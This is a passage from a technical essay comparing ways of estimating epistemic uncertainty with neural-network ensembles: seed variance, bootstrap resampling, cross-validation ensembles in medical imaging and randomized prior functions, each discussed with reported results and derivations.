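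In Summers and Dinneen's results, the disagreement rate between networks was close to the error rate on CIFAR-10 but well below it on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, their 14-layer network had an error rate of 10.0% and a disagreement rate of 10.7%, and an 18-layer network had rates of 5.1% and 4.8%. On ImageNet, the error rate was 28.1%, but two networks disagreed on only 20.7% of images.

Calibration is good evidence that disagreement is informative, even when it arises from something as arbitrary as rounding. But calibration ties disagreement to the total error rate, which includes mistakes on inherently ambiguous images. Suppose 70% of a set of blurred images show cats and 30% show dogs, with nothing in the images to tell them apart. Calibrated runs would split 70 to 30 on them, and more data would not change that, so disagreement over labels would be partly aleatoric.

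Runs do differ in quality on unfamiliar images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that the real standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test images, 0.257 points on a set of sketches, and about 0.18 points on two other sets of unusual images. Training on ImageNet photographs evidently constrains how a network handles similar photographs much more than how it handles sketches.

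### Ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained network

Many networks are now pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned, meaning trained more briefly on a specific task. Pretraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers may prefer to build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained network several times. The members then share most of their training history.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks saw code names for the cities but not their coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the networks to calculate angles among cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested them on questions that mixed the two groups. The networks had nearly the same pretraining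 loss, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks with 14 seeds each, the results for each network varied much less, except for networks of borderline quality.

An ensemble fine-tuned from one of these networks would therefore miss most of the variation in how well the method generalizes. Its members could still disagree on individual questions, because networks with equal accuracy can get different ones wrong. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuning seeds that both reach 60% accuracy although only 20% of their predictions overlap.

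Fine-tuning is usually much more stable than training from scratch, but not always. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from three pretraining checkpoints. On two tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most sensitive to small changes. It had been trained on the same text about 100 times, so the later steps added little new information.

Model size can matter too. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Both learned from the same 3,668 examples, so a difference in the fine-tuning data cannot explain the gap.

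### Instability or missing data

In the linear and infinitely wide models described earlier, members disagree because they start from different functions and training preserves some of that difference. In those models, members whose initial weights differed by one bit would barely disagree. Real networks that start one bit apart disagree about as much as networks that start from completely different weights. The amount of disagreement therefore depends mainly on how strongly training amplifies differences, and very little on which source of randomness produced them.

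That amplification depends on choices unrelated to the amount of data. When Summers and Dinneen made their 14-layer network 64 times wider, in steps, using the same training images, disagreement fell from 40.8% to 3.8%. Wider networks are generally more accurate, so part of this drop may reflect better predictions.

Longer training can instead increase disagreement. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) studies simplified models that go through the same examples repeatedly. Averaging reduces the variance across members but not the error they share, as in the earlier split into seed and data variance. In the case the paper analyzes most closely, where the number of features equals the number of noiseless examples, the variance keeps growing with training time while the shared error stays bounded. Disagreement would then rise even though the members had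 received no less information.

One reply to these results, based on the informal argument from the first section, is that instability can change a prediction only if the data allow more than one answer. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, two networks still agreed on almost 90% of images, however chaotic their training was. The share of runs that classify a given image correctly is also a stable property of that image and the training method, even though the result of any single run is unpredictable. On this view, the source of randomness shouldn't matter, because any small disturbance will reveal which predictions the data don't determine.

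Weather forecasters similarly run a simulation several times from slightly different starting conditions and distrust the forecast where the results diverge. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the divergence gives them information about the weather. But in a neural network, the divergence comes from chaos in the training procedure, so a different procedure could produce more or less of it for the same images.

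An experiment could separate these two explanations by changing the data and the stability of training independently. Researchers could first remove 90% of the horse pictures from CIFAR-10 while keeping the number of training steps the same. If disagreement reflects missing data, it should rise for horses and perhaps for deer, but hardly at all for trucks. They could then restore the horse pictures and make training less stable, for example by raising the learning rate more abruptly at the start, while choosing the other settings to keep accuracy the same. Disagreement should barely change if it reflects missing data, but should rise for many kinds of images if it mainly reflects instability.

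It would also help to compare disagreement image by image, because the table above gives only averages. If the members of a one-bit ensemble disagreed on different images from the members of an ensemble with new seeds, disagreement in at least one of the ensembles would be a poor guide to missing data. With artificial data whose outcome probabilities are known, researchers could also distinguish inputs with noisy outcomes from inputs for which the networks had too little training data.

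Jordan trained CIFAR-10 networks either on 20% of the training images or without data augmentation, and each change lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%. Accuracy varied 3.5 times as much between runs without augmentation, even though those networks had five times as many original images. Averaging a large ensemble also raised their accuracy more, to 91.2% compared with 89.8%, which suggests that their mistakes were more varied. This counts against treating disagreement as a simple measure of how much data is missing. However, augmentation also supplies knowledge, since networks learn from mirrored images that the direction a cat faces doesn't change its label. Jordan also compared overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the extra variation fell on the images that the training data covered worst.

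## Bootstrap resampling compared with random initialization

New seeds, rounding errors and single-bit changes make networks disagree even when the training data stay the same. The bootstrap changes the data each member is trained on. It is popular for ensembles of decision trees, and some researchers also use it for dynamics models, which predict the results of a robot's actions. Researchers usually leave it out of deep ensembles because it made predictions worse in early experiments.

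### Why most deep ensembles don't resample

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) compares ensembles of four or five image classifiers whose members differed only in their initial weights, only in their bootstrap samples of the training images, or in both. The table shows test accuracy after averaging the members' predictions.

| Network and dataset | Single network | New initial weights | Resampled images | Both |
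|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 80.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| AlexNet type, ImageNet | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| Network in Network, ImageNet | 58.9% | 64.1% | 55.0% | 60.5% |

Ensembles whose members differed only in their random initial weights did better than ensembles trained on bootstrap samples in every comparison, and one bootstrap ensemble did worse than a single network. A bootstrap sample of CIFAR-10 contains only about 31,500 distinct images, and the rest are duplicates. To test whether the missing images or the duplicates lowered accuracy, Lee and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 31,500 distinct images and no duplicates. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the loss came mainly from the missing images.

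Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling did harm, though they give no figures, and they explain why it is a poor choice for neural networks. Resampling is useful when training would otherwise give every member the same answer, but random initialization already makes networks differ while letting each one train on all the data.

Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that bootstrapping had no benefit over simpler ensembles, even after they adjusted for the share of distinct examples. They questioned whether randomizing the data has much to do with uncertainty in deep learning. Dwaracherla and colleagues object that these experiments used small ensembles and low-noise problems, and scored predictions one input at a time. In their own tests, resampling helped when the noise level varied across inputs.

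A more basic objection to using any of these results to choose a measure of epistemic uncertainty is that the experiments did not check whether the members disagreed by the right amount. They scored only the averaged prediction, by its accuracy or by how well its probabilities matched the outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. Every member of a plain ensemble estimates the probability of heads as 0.7, so their disagreement is zero. Bootstrapped estimates scatter around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.046, which is the right size for 100 tosses. Both ensembles forecast 0.7 on average, so scoring that forecast cannot show which one has the right amount of disagreement.

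### Splitting the bootstrap's spread

Jain and Bates use the bootstrap to justify deep ensembles that don't use it. Their argument starts from the Bayesian mutual information. For a large dataset and a well-behaved model, they show that it is approximately

$$I\approx\frac12\sum_k\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ and the variance is that of the model's estimate of it. In the coin example, the variance is $0.7\times0.3/100=0.0021$ for both heads and tails, so the mutual information is about 0.005 nats. Bootstrapped estimates have almost the same variance, and therefore almost the same mutual information. Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the bootstrap's value to the Bayesian one approaches 1 as data accumulate.

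They then split the bootstrap's value into two parts. Let $p_{D',s}$ be the prediction of a network trained on a reweighted dataset $D'$ with seed $s$, let $\bar p_{D'}$ be its average over seeds, and let $\bar p$ be the average over everything. Then

$$I_b=\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_{D'}\bigl[H(\bar p_{D'})\bigr]}_{\text{resampling part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D'}\bigl[H(\bar p_{D'})-\mathbb{E}_s[H(p_{D',s})]\bigr]}_{\text{seed part}}.$$

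Suppose two networks trained on one reweighted dataset give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and two trained on another give it 0.7 and 0.3. The averages for the two datasets are 0.7 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.6. Resampling accounts for 0.021 nats of the disagreement, and the random seeds account for 0.092 nats. A plain deep ensemble uses a single dataset, so it can estimate only something like the seed part.

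To measure both parts, Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on the full dataset and another 25 on each of 25 reweighted versions, or 650 networks per task. For ImageNet, they used 10 in place of 25. The table compares the parts by the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin, across test inputs. The last column is calculated from the two slopes. For example, the CIFAR-10 value is 0.98/(1 + 0.11).

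| Task | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Plain ensemble relative to seed part | Implied share of the total that a plain ensemble captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

Ranking the test inputs by disagreement in plain ensembles also gave much the same order as ranking them by the seed part of the uncertainty, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture the larger part of a sound estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

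The variance due to resampling is hard to measure, and there are errors in both directions. An average over 25 seeds still contains about one twenty-fifth of the seed variance, which the calculation counts as an effect of the data. Removing it would lower the ratio on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to about 0.07. On ImageNet, where only 10 seeds were used, the ratio would fall from 0.30 to about 0.20.

The random example weights probably bias the ratio in the opposite direction, because every example keeps a positive weight and a large network can fit every training example whatever its weight. In the extreme case of a linear model with more parameters than data points, training from a given start reaches the same fit however the examples are weighted. The resampling part is then exactly zero, even though a fresh dataset with different inputs would change the predictions. When Jain and Bates used the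 ordinary bootstrap, which drops examples, the ratio rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.37 to 0.47 on AG News, but fell from 0.66 to 0.61 on the skin images.

The ratio also depends on whether the model uses pretraining, so it is not a measure of how scarce the data are. With only 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.21, well below the figure for 120,000 news articles. For the articles, Jain and Bates fine-tuned a pretrained language model in which only the last layer started from random weights. For the skin images, they trained a small network on features from a pretrained one. Both methods make the seed part smaller than training from scratch does, which raises the ratio. The skin dataset is also small, so its high ratio could come from either the pretraining or the scarcity of data.

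### The same finding with the opposite verdict

Jiménez and colleagues measured the effect of the training data without a bootstrap. Besides the artificial problem from the first section, they used 1.2 million New York taxi trips, split into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 trips to stand in for new samples from the same source. They trained five networks on each subset to predict trip duration.

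Their results imply that the variance across all 500 networks averaged 0.0129 over the test trips, of which about 0.0096 came from the seeds and 0.0033 from the data. The data part was about 0.34 times the seed part, within the range that Jain and Bates found. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a disagreement of 0.0083, which is 86% of the seed part and 64% of the total, the same share as for AG News.

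The two teams' numbers agree closely, even though they used different tasks and different measures of spread. Jain and Bates call the result a justification of deep ensembles because ensembles capture most of the uncertainty, while Jiménez and colleagues call existing methods "fundamentally incomplete" because they leave some of it out.

Part of this dispute is about what the measure is used for. In the artificial problem, the seed and data parts rose and fell together across inputs, so an ensemble that misses the data part could still rank inputs well. That would suffice for choosing which data to collect, but not for acting on a fixed threshold. No standard correction would fix the threshold, because the share that the ensemble captures ranges from 51% to 88% in the table. The ranking may also be less reliable where data are scarce. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, the rank correlation between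 the plain ensemble and the seed part fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

Bootstrapping the ensemble did not recover the missing variance. On the taxi data, a bootstrapped ensemble had a disagreement of 0.0082, almost the same as the plain one. On the artificial problem with 500 examples, the total variance was 0.013, while the plain ensemble showed 0.004 and the bootstrapped one 0.003. Jiménez and colleagues trained each bootstrapped member on only 60% of the examples, so another version of the bootstrap might do better. They also note that a bootstrap can draw only on examples in the dataset. If the bootstrap underestimates the total variance for networks in general, then Jain and Bates are comparing ensembles with a standard that is too low.

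### Errors that all members share

The teams also differ over bias, the gap between the true value and the average prediction over all datasets and seeds. Jain and Bates's theorem assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, and it applies in the limit of unlimited data, so it does not involve bias. Jiménez and colleagues count bias as epistemic uncertainty and show that it tends to appear as noise in an ensemble's uncertainty estimates.

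The reason lies in the regression loss. If a network predicts a mean $\mu$ where the true mean is $f$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, its expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\log v+\frac{\sigma^2+(f-\mu)^2}{2v},$$

where $v$ is the variance it predicts. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v=\sigma^2+(f-\mu)^2$. Suppose the true mean is 1.0, the noise variance is 0.01 and every member predicts 0.7. Each member then learns a variance of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The ensemble reports ten times the true noise and no epistemic uncertainty at all.

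In the artificial problem, the bias was larger than the disagreement. With 100 training examples, the ensemble's predictions were off by 0.147 on average. The square of that, about 0.022, is three times the disagreement of 0.007. With 500 examples, the average bias fell to 0.100 and the disagreement to 0.004.

Jiménez and colleagues say that more data do not correct the overestimated noise in the hardest region, but the error in the predicted noise level, averaged over all inputs, roughly halved with more data, from 0.235 to 0.122. This strengthens their case for counting bias as epistemic, because much of what the ensemble labeled as irreducible noise went away. Resampling cannot reveal this kind of error, because members trained on different samples can all smooth over the same detail.

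### Whether the theorem covers seed variance

The defense of deep ensembles depends on combining a theorem about the bootstrap with the finding that most of the bootstrap's spread comes from random seeds, but the two don't fit together well.

The theorem assumes that the model is identifiable, so that only one setting of the weights gives the true probabilities, and that training gets very close to the best fit. Under these assumptions, two runs on the same data must reach nearly the same weights, whatever their seeds. The difference between their weights shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the typical size of the change from drawing a new dataset of $n$ examples. The seed's share of the total should therefore become negligible.

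In the coin example, the loss is convex, so all the disagreement comes from resampling rather than the random seed. The same is true of the two-weight logistic regression that Jain and Bates use to introduce their method. Its bootstrapped fits reproduce the Bayesian uncertainty very closely, but the members of a fully trained plain deep ensemble of that model would not disagree.

In the experiments on deep networks, the part of the spread due to the random seed was 1.5 to 9 times the part due to resampling. These networks are therefore far from meeting the theorem's conditions, so it provides no guarantee about the part of the spread that ensembles capture. Jain and Bates acknowledge that identifiability and a correctly specified model are doubtful assumptions for deep networks. Some theory exists for the bootstrap in neural networks, but *Neural Bootstrapper* (2020) mentions only a study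 of one-layer networks under strong regularity conditions.

Seed variance may still be informative. In the linear model with more weights than data, it was proportional to the Bayesian posterior variance. Despite the problem of scale, this proportionality is probably a better defense of deep ensembles than the bootstrap argument, because it explains why predictions should depend most on the seed where data are missing.

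### Averaging seed variance away

Jain and Bates suggest that someone who wants to reduce the uncertainty of a prediction may do better to train a bigger ensemble than to collect more data.

This is right for the variance of the averaged prediction. On the taxi data, a single network has a variance of 0.0129. Averaging ten networks divides the seed part by ten, which leaves 0.0033 from the data and 0.00096 from the seed, or about 0.0043 in total. With a hundred networks, the variance is about 0.0034, nearly all of it from the data, so adding more networks would barely reduce it.

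The disagreement between members does not fall as the ensemble grows. On these figures, it stays near 0.0096 whether there are ten members or a hundred. That is lower than the variance of one network's prediction and more than twice the variance of the ten-network average, so an engineer who reports it alongside the average is not giving the variance of either.

A Bayesian could fairly reply that disagreement shouldn't shrink as the ensemble grows, because computing a posterior mean more precisely leaves the uncertainty around it unchanged. But then Jain and Bates are wrong to recommend bigger ensembles as a way to reduce uncertainty. If their advice is right, disagreement is training noise that more computation can remove, and it isn't epistemic under the usual definition, which refers to missing data. Jain and Bates need the Bayesian interpretation to justify ensembles, so they can't consistently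 give this advice.

A broader definition avoids the conflict. Jiménez and colleagues count uncertainty as epistemic if more data, a better model or a different learning algorithm could reduce it. This includes seed variance, as well as data variance and bias, both of which a plain ensemble leaves out.

### Testing the size of the intervals

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, ran the test that the early experiments lacked. For each of eight standard regression datasets, such as Boston house prices and concrete strength, they fitted a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and treated it as the true function. A second forest set the noise level. They could then generate any number of new sets of outcomes and check each prediction against a known truth.

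Each method produced intervals that should contain the true value 80% of the time. The actual rate at each input is the fraction of 100 simulated datasets in which the interval contained the true value. The score is the squared gap between this rate and 80%, averaged across inputs. A method that achieves exactly 80% at every input scores 0, and one whose intervals never contain the true value scores 0.64.

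On the concrete data, a plain ensemble scored 0.082, with intervals that tended to be too narrow, and an ordinary bootstrap scored 0.33. The bootstrap scored worst of the four methods on six of the eight datasets. On one dataset it scored 0.62, which means that its intervals almost always missed. Its prediction error was often about 20% larger than the plain ensemble's because each member saw fewer distinct examples. That difference seems too small to explain intervals that almost always miss, so this version of the bootstrap may also have had another problem.

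Sluijterman and colleagues propose a different kind of resampling that keeps every example:

1. Train each member on the full dataset, and save a copy of it 70% of the way through.
2. Use the finished member's predicted mean and noise to generate a new outcome for every training input.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training with the new outcomes.
4. Take the average squared difference between each finished member and its retrained copy as the data variance.

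A network retrained from a copy saved late in training is likely to reach the same minimum of the loss as the original, so the difference between the two should reflect the new outcomes and not a new random path. Only the original members' predictions are averaged, so accuracy does not suffer. The interval adds the data variance to the seed variance divided by the number of members, following the formula for an average of networks.

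This method scored 0.026 on the concrete data and beat the plain ensemble on seven of the eight datasets, but it requires about 30% more training. Sluijterman and colleagues acknowledge that it still fails where all members share a large error, because an interval centered on the wrong value can easily miss the right one. They also advise against using such intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs.

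Sluijterman and colleagues' estimates of the two kinds of variance differ from those for images. On four datasets, the data variance was between 0.6 and 0.94 times the seed variance. On a larger protein dataset, it exceeded the seed variance with fewer than about 5,000 training examples. Noisy outcomes probably explain the difference from images, since a new draw can shift the best fit considerably, whereas CIFAR-10 labels are mostly unambiguous. Sluijterman and colleagues redrew only the outcomes, so these figures exclude variance from the inputs.

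They also found that the data variance shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ examples, more slowly than the $1/N$ that standard large-sample theory predicts. This is another sign that results for well-behaved statistical models don't apply directly to networks of this kind.

### Cross-validation ensembles in medical imaging

Some researchers vary the training data between ensemble members without meaning to. Software that outlines organs and tumors in medical scans often uses five-fold cross-validation. It divides the scans into five groups and trains five networks, each on four of the groups, so it can test each network on the group left out. The widely used program nnU-Net does this by default. Since the five networks already exist, researchers often treat their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

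*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) examined 14 studies of uncertainty in this field. Seven called a cross-validation ensemble a deep ensemble, and only three trained a standard deep ensemble, in which every member learns from the same scans.

Kirscher and colleagues argue that cross-validation mixes epistemic uncertainty with variation due to missing examples. A statistician would say nearly the opposite, because variation due to which examples a network saw is part of epistemic uncertainty, and a plain ensemble lacks it. Cross-validation captures this variation but understates it. For example, the average of $n$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$ would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ across new sets of measurements. Five averages that each leave out a different fifth of the measurements have an expected variance of only a quarter of that, because any two of them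 share most of their data. The jackknife, a statistical method based on such averages, corrects for this by multiplying their variance by four, but the ensembles in these studies use the raw disagreement.

Kirscher and colleagues compared five-member deep ensembles with five-member cross-validation ensembles on pelvic MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and retinal photographs, each outlined by several experts. The two types were about equally accurate, but the deep ensemble's confidence matched its accuracy better on all three datasets. On the MRI scans, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.7 percentage points for the deep ensemble and 19.3 for the cross-validation ensemble.

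Each cross-validation member trained on only 80% of the images, whereas the deep ensemble's members trained on all of them. Lee and colleagues had the same problem in 2015. Their solution, which would work here too, was to train every member of a deep ensemble on the same reduced share of the data. Doing so here with 80% of the images would show how much of the difference comes from varying the data and how much from having less of it.

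Cross-validation ensembles did slightly better at showing where the experts disagreed. On the retina photographs, their total uncertainty had a correlation of 0.737 with the variation among experts, compared with 0.729 for the deep ensemble. But disagreement among experts about a blurred boundary is evidence of ambiguity in the image, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty, so the higher correlation doesn't make cross-validation a better measure of epistemic uncertainty.

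Only one of the comparisons used disagreement to decide which cases a doctor should check. Kirscher and colleagues ranked the images by how much the members' outlines differed, then measured the average error of the images the system would keep as it referred more of the most uncertain ones. They recommend deep ensembles for this purpose. The deep ensemble scored better on all three datasets, but the margins were small (9.3 against 9.7, 4.4 against 4.6 and 5.5 against 5.7, where lower is better) and none was statistically significant. On the evidence so far, hospitals have little reason to prefer one kind of ensemble over the other for choosing which scans to refer.

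## Randomized prior functions as a correction

A bootstrap only reuses the examples in a dataset, so it cannot make ensemble members disagree in a region where every example has the same label. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with eleven training points. The inputs run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and every label is 0 except the last, which is 5. They fitted ensembles of small networks to these points and examined the predictions for inputs below −1 and above 1.

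The members of a plain ensemble fitted the points exactly and agreed almost everywhere, even far from the data. Bootstrapped members disagreed widely to the right, because about 35% of resamples leave out the last point and so contain only zeros. They barely disagreed to the left, because every resample contains only zeros there. But zeros between −1 and 0.8 don't establish that the function stays at zero below −1.

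Osband and colleagues therefore add to each member a different random function that training does not change. The members then disagreed on both sides.

### How the correction works

The fixed function is called a randomized prior function. An ensemble of $M$ members with prior functions takes five steps:

1. Give each member its own random starting weights, as in an ordinary ensemble.
2. Make a separate noisy copy of the dataset for each member, either by adding random noise to the labels or by bootstrapping.
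3. Draw a second random network $p_m$ for each member and freeze it. This is the prior function.
4. Train the member's own network $f_m$ so that the sum $f_m(x)+p_m(x)$ fits the noisy data.
5. Use the $M$ sums as the ensemble's predictions.

Each trained network learns to cancel its prior function at the training inputs. If one member's prior function is 0.8 at a training input whose label is 0, its trained network learns to output −0.8 there. At a distant input, the prior function might be 1.5 and the trained network −0.6, so the member predicts 0.9. Another member has a different prior function and will probably predict a different value. How much the members disagree there depends on how far the trained networks' corrections extend beyond the data.

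For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The earlier problem of estimating one unknown number from $n$ measurements $y_i$, with prior and noise variances of 1, shows why. Each member now draws its own value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, adds fresh noise $z_i$ of variance 1 to every measurement, and minimizes

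$$\tfrac12\sum_i(y_i+z_i-\theta)^2+\tfrac12(\theta-\tilde\theta)^2 .$$

The solution is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i(y_i+z_i)+\tilde\theta}{n+1}.$$

The random terms have mean zero, so the members' average is the posterior mean. Their variance is

$$\frac{n}{(n+1)^2}+\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}=\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is exactly the posterior variance. The label noise contributes the first term and the prior draw contributes the second. Before any measurements, all the disagreement comes from the prior. After one measurement, each source contributes 0.25, and after nine the noise contributes 0.09 and the prior only 0.01.

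The same argument works for any number of weights. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and each weight has prior variance $\lambda$, the posterior covariance is $A^{-1}$, where $A=X^\top X/\sigma^2+I/\lambda$. Each member's weights are

$$\hat\theta=A^{-1}\bigl(X^\top\tilde y/\sigma^2+\tilde\theta/\lambda\bigr),$$

where $\tilde y$ holds the noisy labels. The random part inside the parentheses has covariance $A$, so the weights have covariance $A^{-1}AA^{-1}=A^{-1}$.

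This version pulls the weights toward a random draw instead of adding a frozen function. The two methods are equivalent in a linear model, where adding two functions adds their weights, but they differ in a deep network. Osband and colleagues prefer the frozen function because starting weights also affect how well training works, so the values that suit training may not suit the prior. They describe the linear result as a sanity check and don't claim it guarantees anything for deep networks.

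### Tests in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. In the tests by Osband and colleagues, every ensemble member estimates the future reward from each action. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one member at random, and until the episode ends it takes the actions that member rates highest. If the agent has never received a reward, bootstrapped members may all learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to try anything new. With prior functions, some members will still predict high rewards in places the agent hasn't visited.

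In one test, Osband and colleagues compared ensembles of 20 networks on a grid with $N$ rows and columns. The agent starts at the top left, drops one row at each step and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that moves right every time reaches the reward. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes, or about a billion billion for the largest grid, $N=60$. The ensembles trained for at most 500,000 episodes. Only the ensemble with prior functions performed well on large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Pulling the weights toward their random starting values brought little or no benefit.

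In another test, the agent had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it on a cart, and it received a small penalty for moving the cart. Only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive total reward. Prior functions also greatly improved performance in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

These results are good evidence that random priors help agents explore, but weaker evidence that ensemble disagreement measures missing knowledge. In the grid, the agent explores if some member is optimistic enough about the next unvisited square, whether or not that optimism is reasonable. Osband and colleagues take no position on whether the effect is Bayesian in a philosophical sense. They also tuned the size of the prior functions to earn rewards. With small priors, the agent in the pole task soon settled for doing nothing, while the effect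 of larger priors took longer to wear off.

### Supplying the missing variance in wide networks

For very wide networks, adding a random function to each member can turn a deep ensemble into a set of posterior samples without restricting training to the last layer. The members start from random functions with covariance $K$, but training spreads corrections according to a different kernel, $\Theta$. He et al. remove this mismatch by adding a random function with covariance $\Theta-K$.

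To construct it, they draw a second set of starting weights and set those of the final layer to zero. If $v$ is the result, the added function is

$$\delta(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^\top v .$$

This is the change in output that the linear approximation predicts if the weights move by $v$. The final-layer entries of $v$ are zero because $K$ already accounts for that layer's contribution to $\Theta$. In the infinite-width limit, $\delta$ is independent of the member's starting function, so their sum has covariance $K+(\Theta-K)=\Theta$. Replacing $K$ with $\Theta$ in the earlier formula for the disagreement then gives exactly the posterior variance with prior covariance $\Theta$.

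In the earlier example of a network with one hidden layer, this correction raises the disagreement at right angles to the training example from 0.924 to 1.949. The average prediction of a large ensemble stays the same, because the added functions have mean zero.

An ordinary random network would not have the same effect. If a prior function has the same architecture as the members and $\beta$ times their initial scale, the starting covariance rises from $K$ to $(1+\beta^2)K$. With noiseless data and infinite width, the variance is $1+\beta^2$ times as large at every input, so the ranking of inputs doesn't change. Osband and colleagues used $\beta=10$ in the grid, which would multiply the variance by 101. Their networks were small, so this calculation may not describe them well, but it suggests that part of the benefit came from greater disagreement at every input.

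He and colleagues first tested their correction on 20 noisy points in two clusters. The corrected ensemble matched the exact posterior with prior $\Theta$, while the plain ensemble was overconfident away from the data. They then trained ensembles on 700,000 records of flight delays from early 2008 and tested them on later flights. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse than plain ones when conditions had changed little since the training period, but better when conditions had changed more.

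The results for images were mixed. With the correction, ensembles trained on handwritten digits had an error rate about 0.2 percentage points higher on new digits. When the test also included letters, which the networks could only get wrong, the corrected ensembles' error rate among predictions with at least 60% confidence was more than 15% lower than the other ensembles'. With CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, the correction improved accuracy on familiar images but had no clear benefit once the test included the unfamiliar ones. Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs improves scores on these tests, so an ensemble with too much disagreement could also do well.

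### Joint predictions

Scores for single predictions depend only on the ensemble's average, so Dwaracherla and colleagues also score joint predictions, which give the probability of a whole set of outcomes.

The earlier pair of members, which give 0.9 and 0.1, assigns probability $(0.9^2+0.1^2)/2=0.41$ to the outcome occurring twice in a row at the same input. The pair that both give 0.5 assigns it 0.25. The table shows each pair's expected logarithmic loss over ten outcomes at that input (lower is better).

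| True probability of the outcome | Members at 0.9 and 0.1 | Both members at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.9 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 0.5 | 9.9 nats | 6.9 nats |

A joint score rewards disagreement among ensemble members when the probability itself is uncertain, and penalizes it when only the outcome is random. It therefore tests epistemic uncertainty more directly than accuracy does. Dwaracherla and colleagues pick two inputs at random and jointly score predictions for ten draws from that pair.

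They compared plain ensembles, ensembles with prior functions, and ensembles with both prior functions and bootstrapping. The first tests used artificial classification problems in which a random network generated the labels. With 100 input features, none of the ensembles differed significantly from a single network on single predictions. On joint predictions, plain ensembles did somewhat better than a single network, and adding prior functions improved the results much further. When the training set was small, a plain ensemble did barely better than guessing.

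Bootstrapping added nothing when the settings were tuned separately for each problem, but it helped when the same settings had to be used for every problem. It also helped when a quarter of the labels in one class were flipped to the other, which made the labels noisier for some inputs than for others. Even then, the improvement was significant only for joint predictions.

The artificial problems favored the prior functions, because the prior functions were random networks with the same architecture as the networks that generated the labels. In real problems, nobody knows what kind of random function the true function resembles.

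Dwaracherla and colleagues trained ensembles with and without prior functions on 10, 100, 1,000 or all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Both kinds made single predictions about equally well, but prior functions again greatly improved joint predictions, especially with few training images. This fits the linear formula, in which the prior's contribution shrinks as data accumulate.

Each CIFAR-10 image has only one label. If every repeat of an image in the joint test carries that label, the test can't distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Two members that give the label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 assign ten repeats of it a joint probability of about 0.17, while two members at 0.5 assign only 0.001. For a given average prediction, more disagreement would then always improve the score on repeats of an image. The CIFAR-10 results would show that prior functions produce useful disagreement,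 but not that they produce the right amount.

Prior functions made little difference to ten-member ensembles in a CIFAR-10 test by Dwaracherla and colleagues, who trained on all 50,000 images after randomly relabeling a quarter of the images in five classes with labels from the other five. Gentle bootstrapping, which kept each example with probability 0.75 or 0.9, clearly improved joint predictions. The researchers suspect that small random convolutional networks are ineffective priors in this setting. The size of the training set may also explain the result, since even in the one-number problem the prior contributes only a tenth of the variance after nine measurements.

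### Why prior functions also need noisy data

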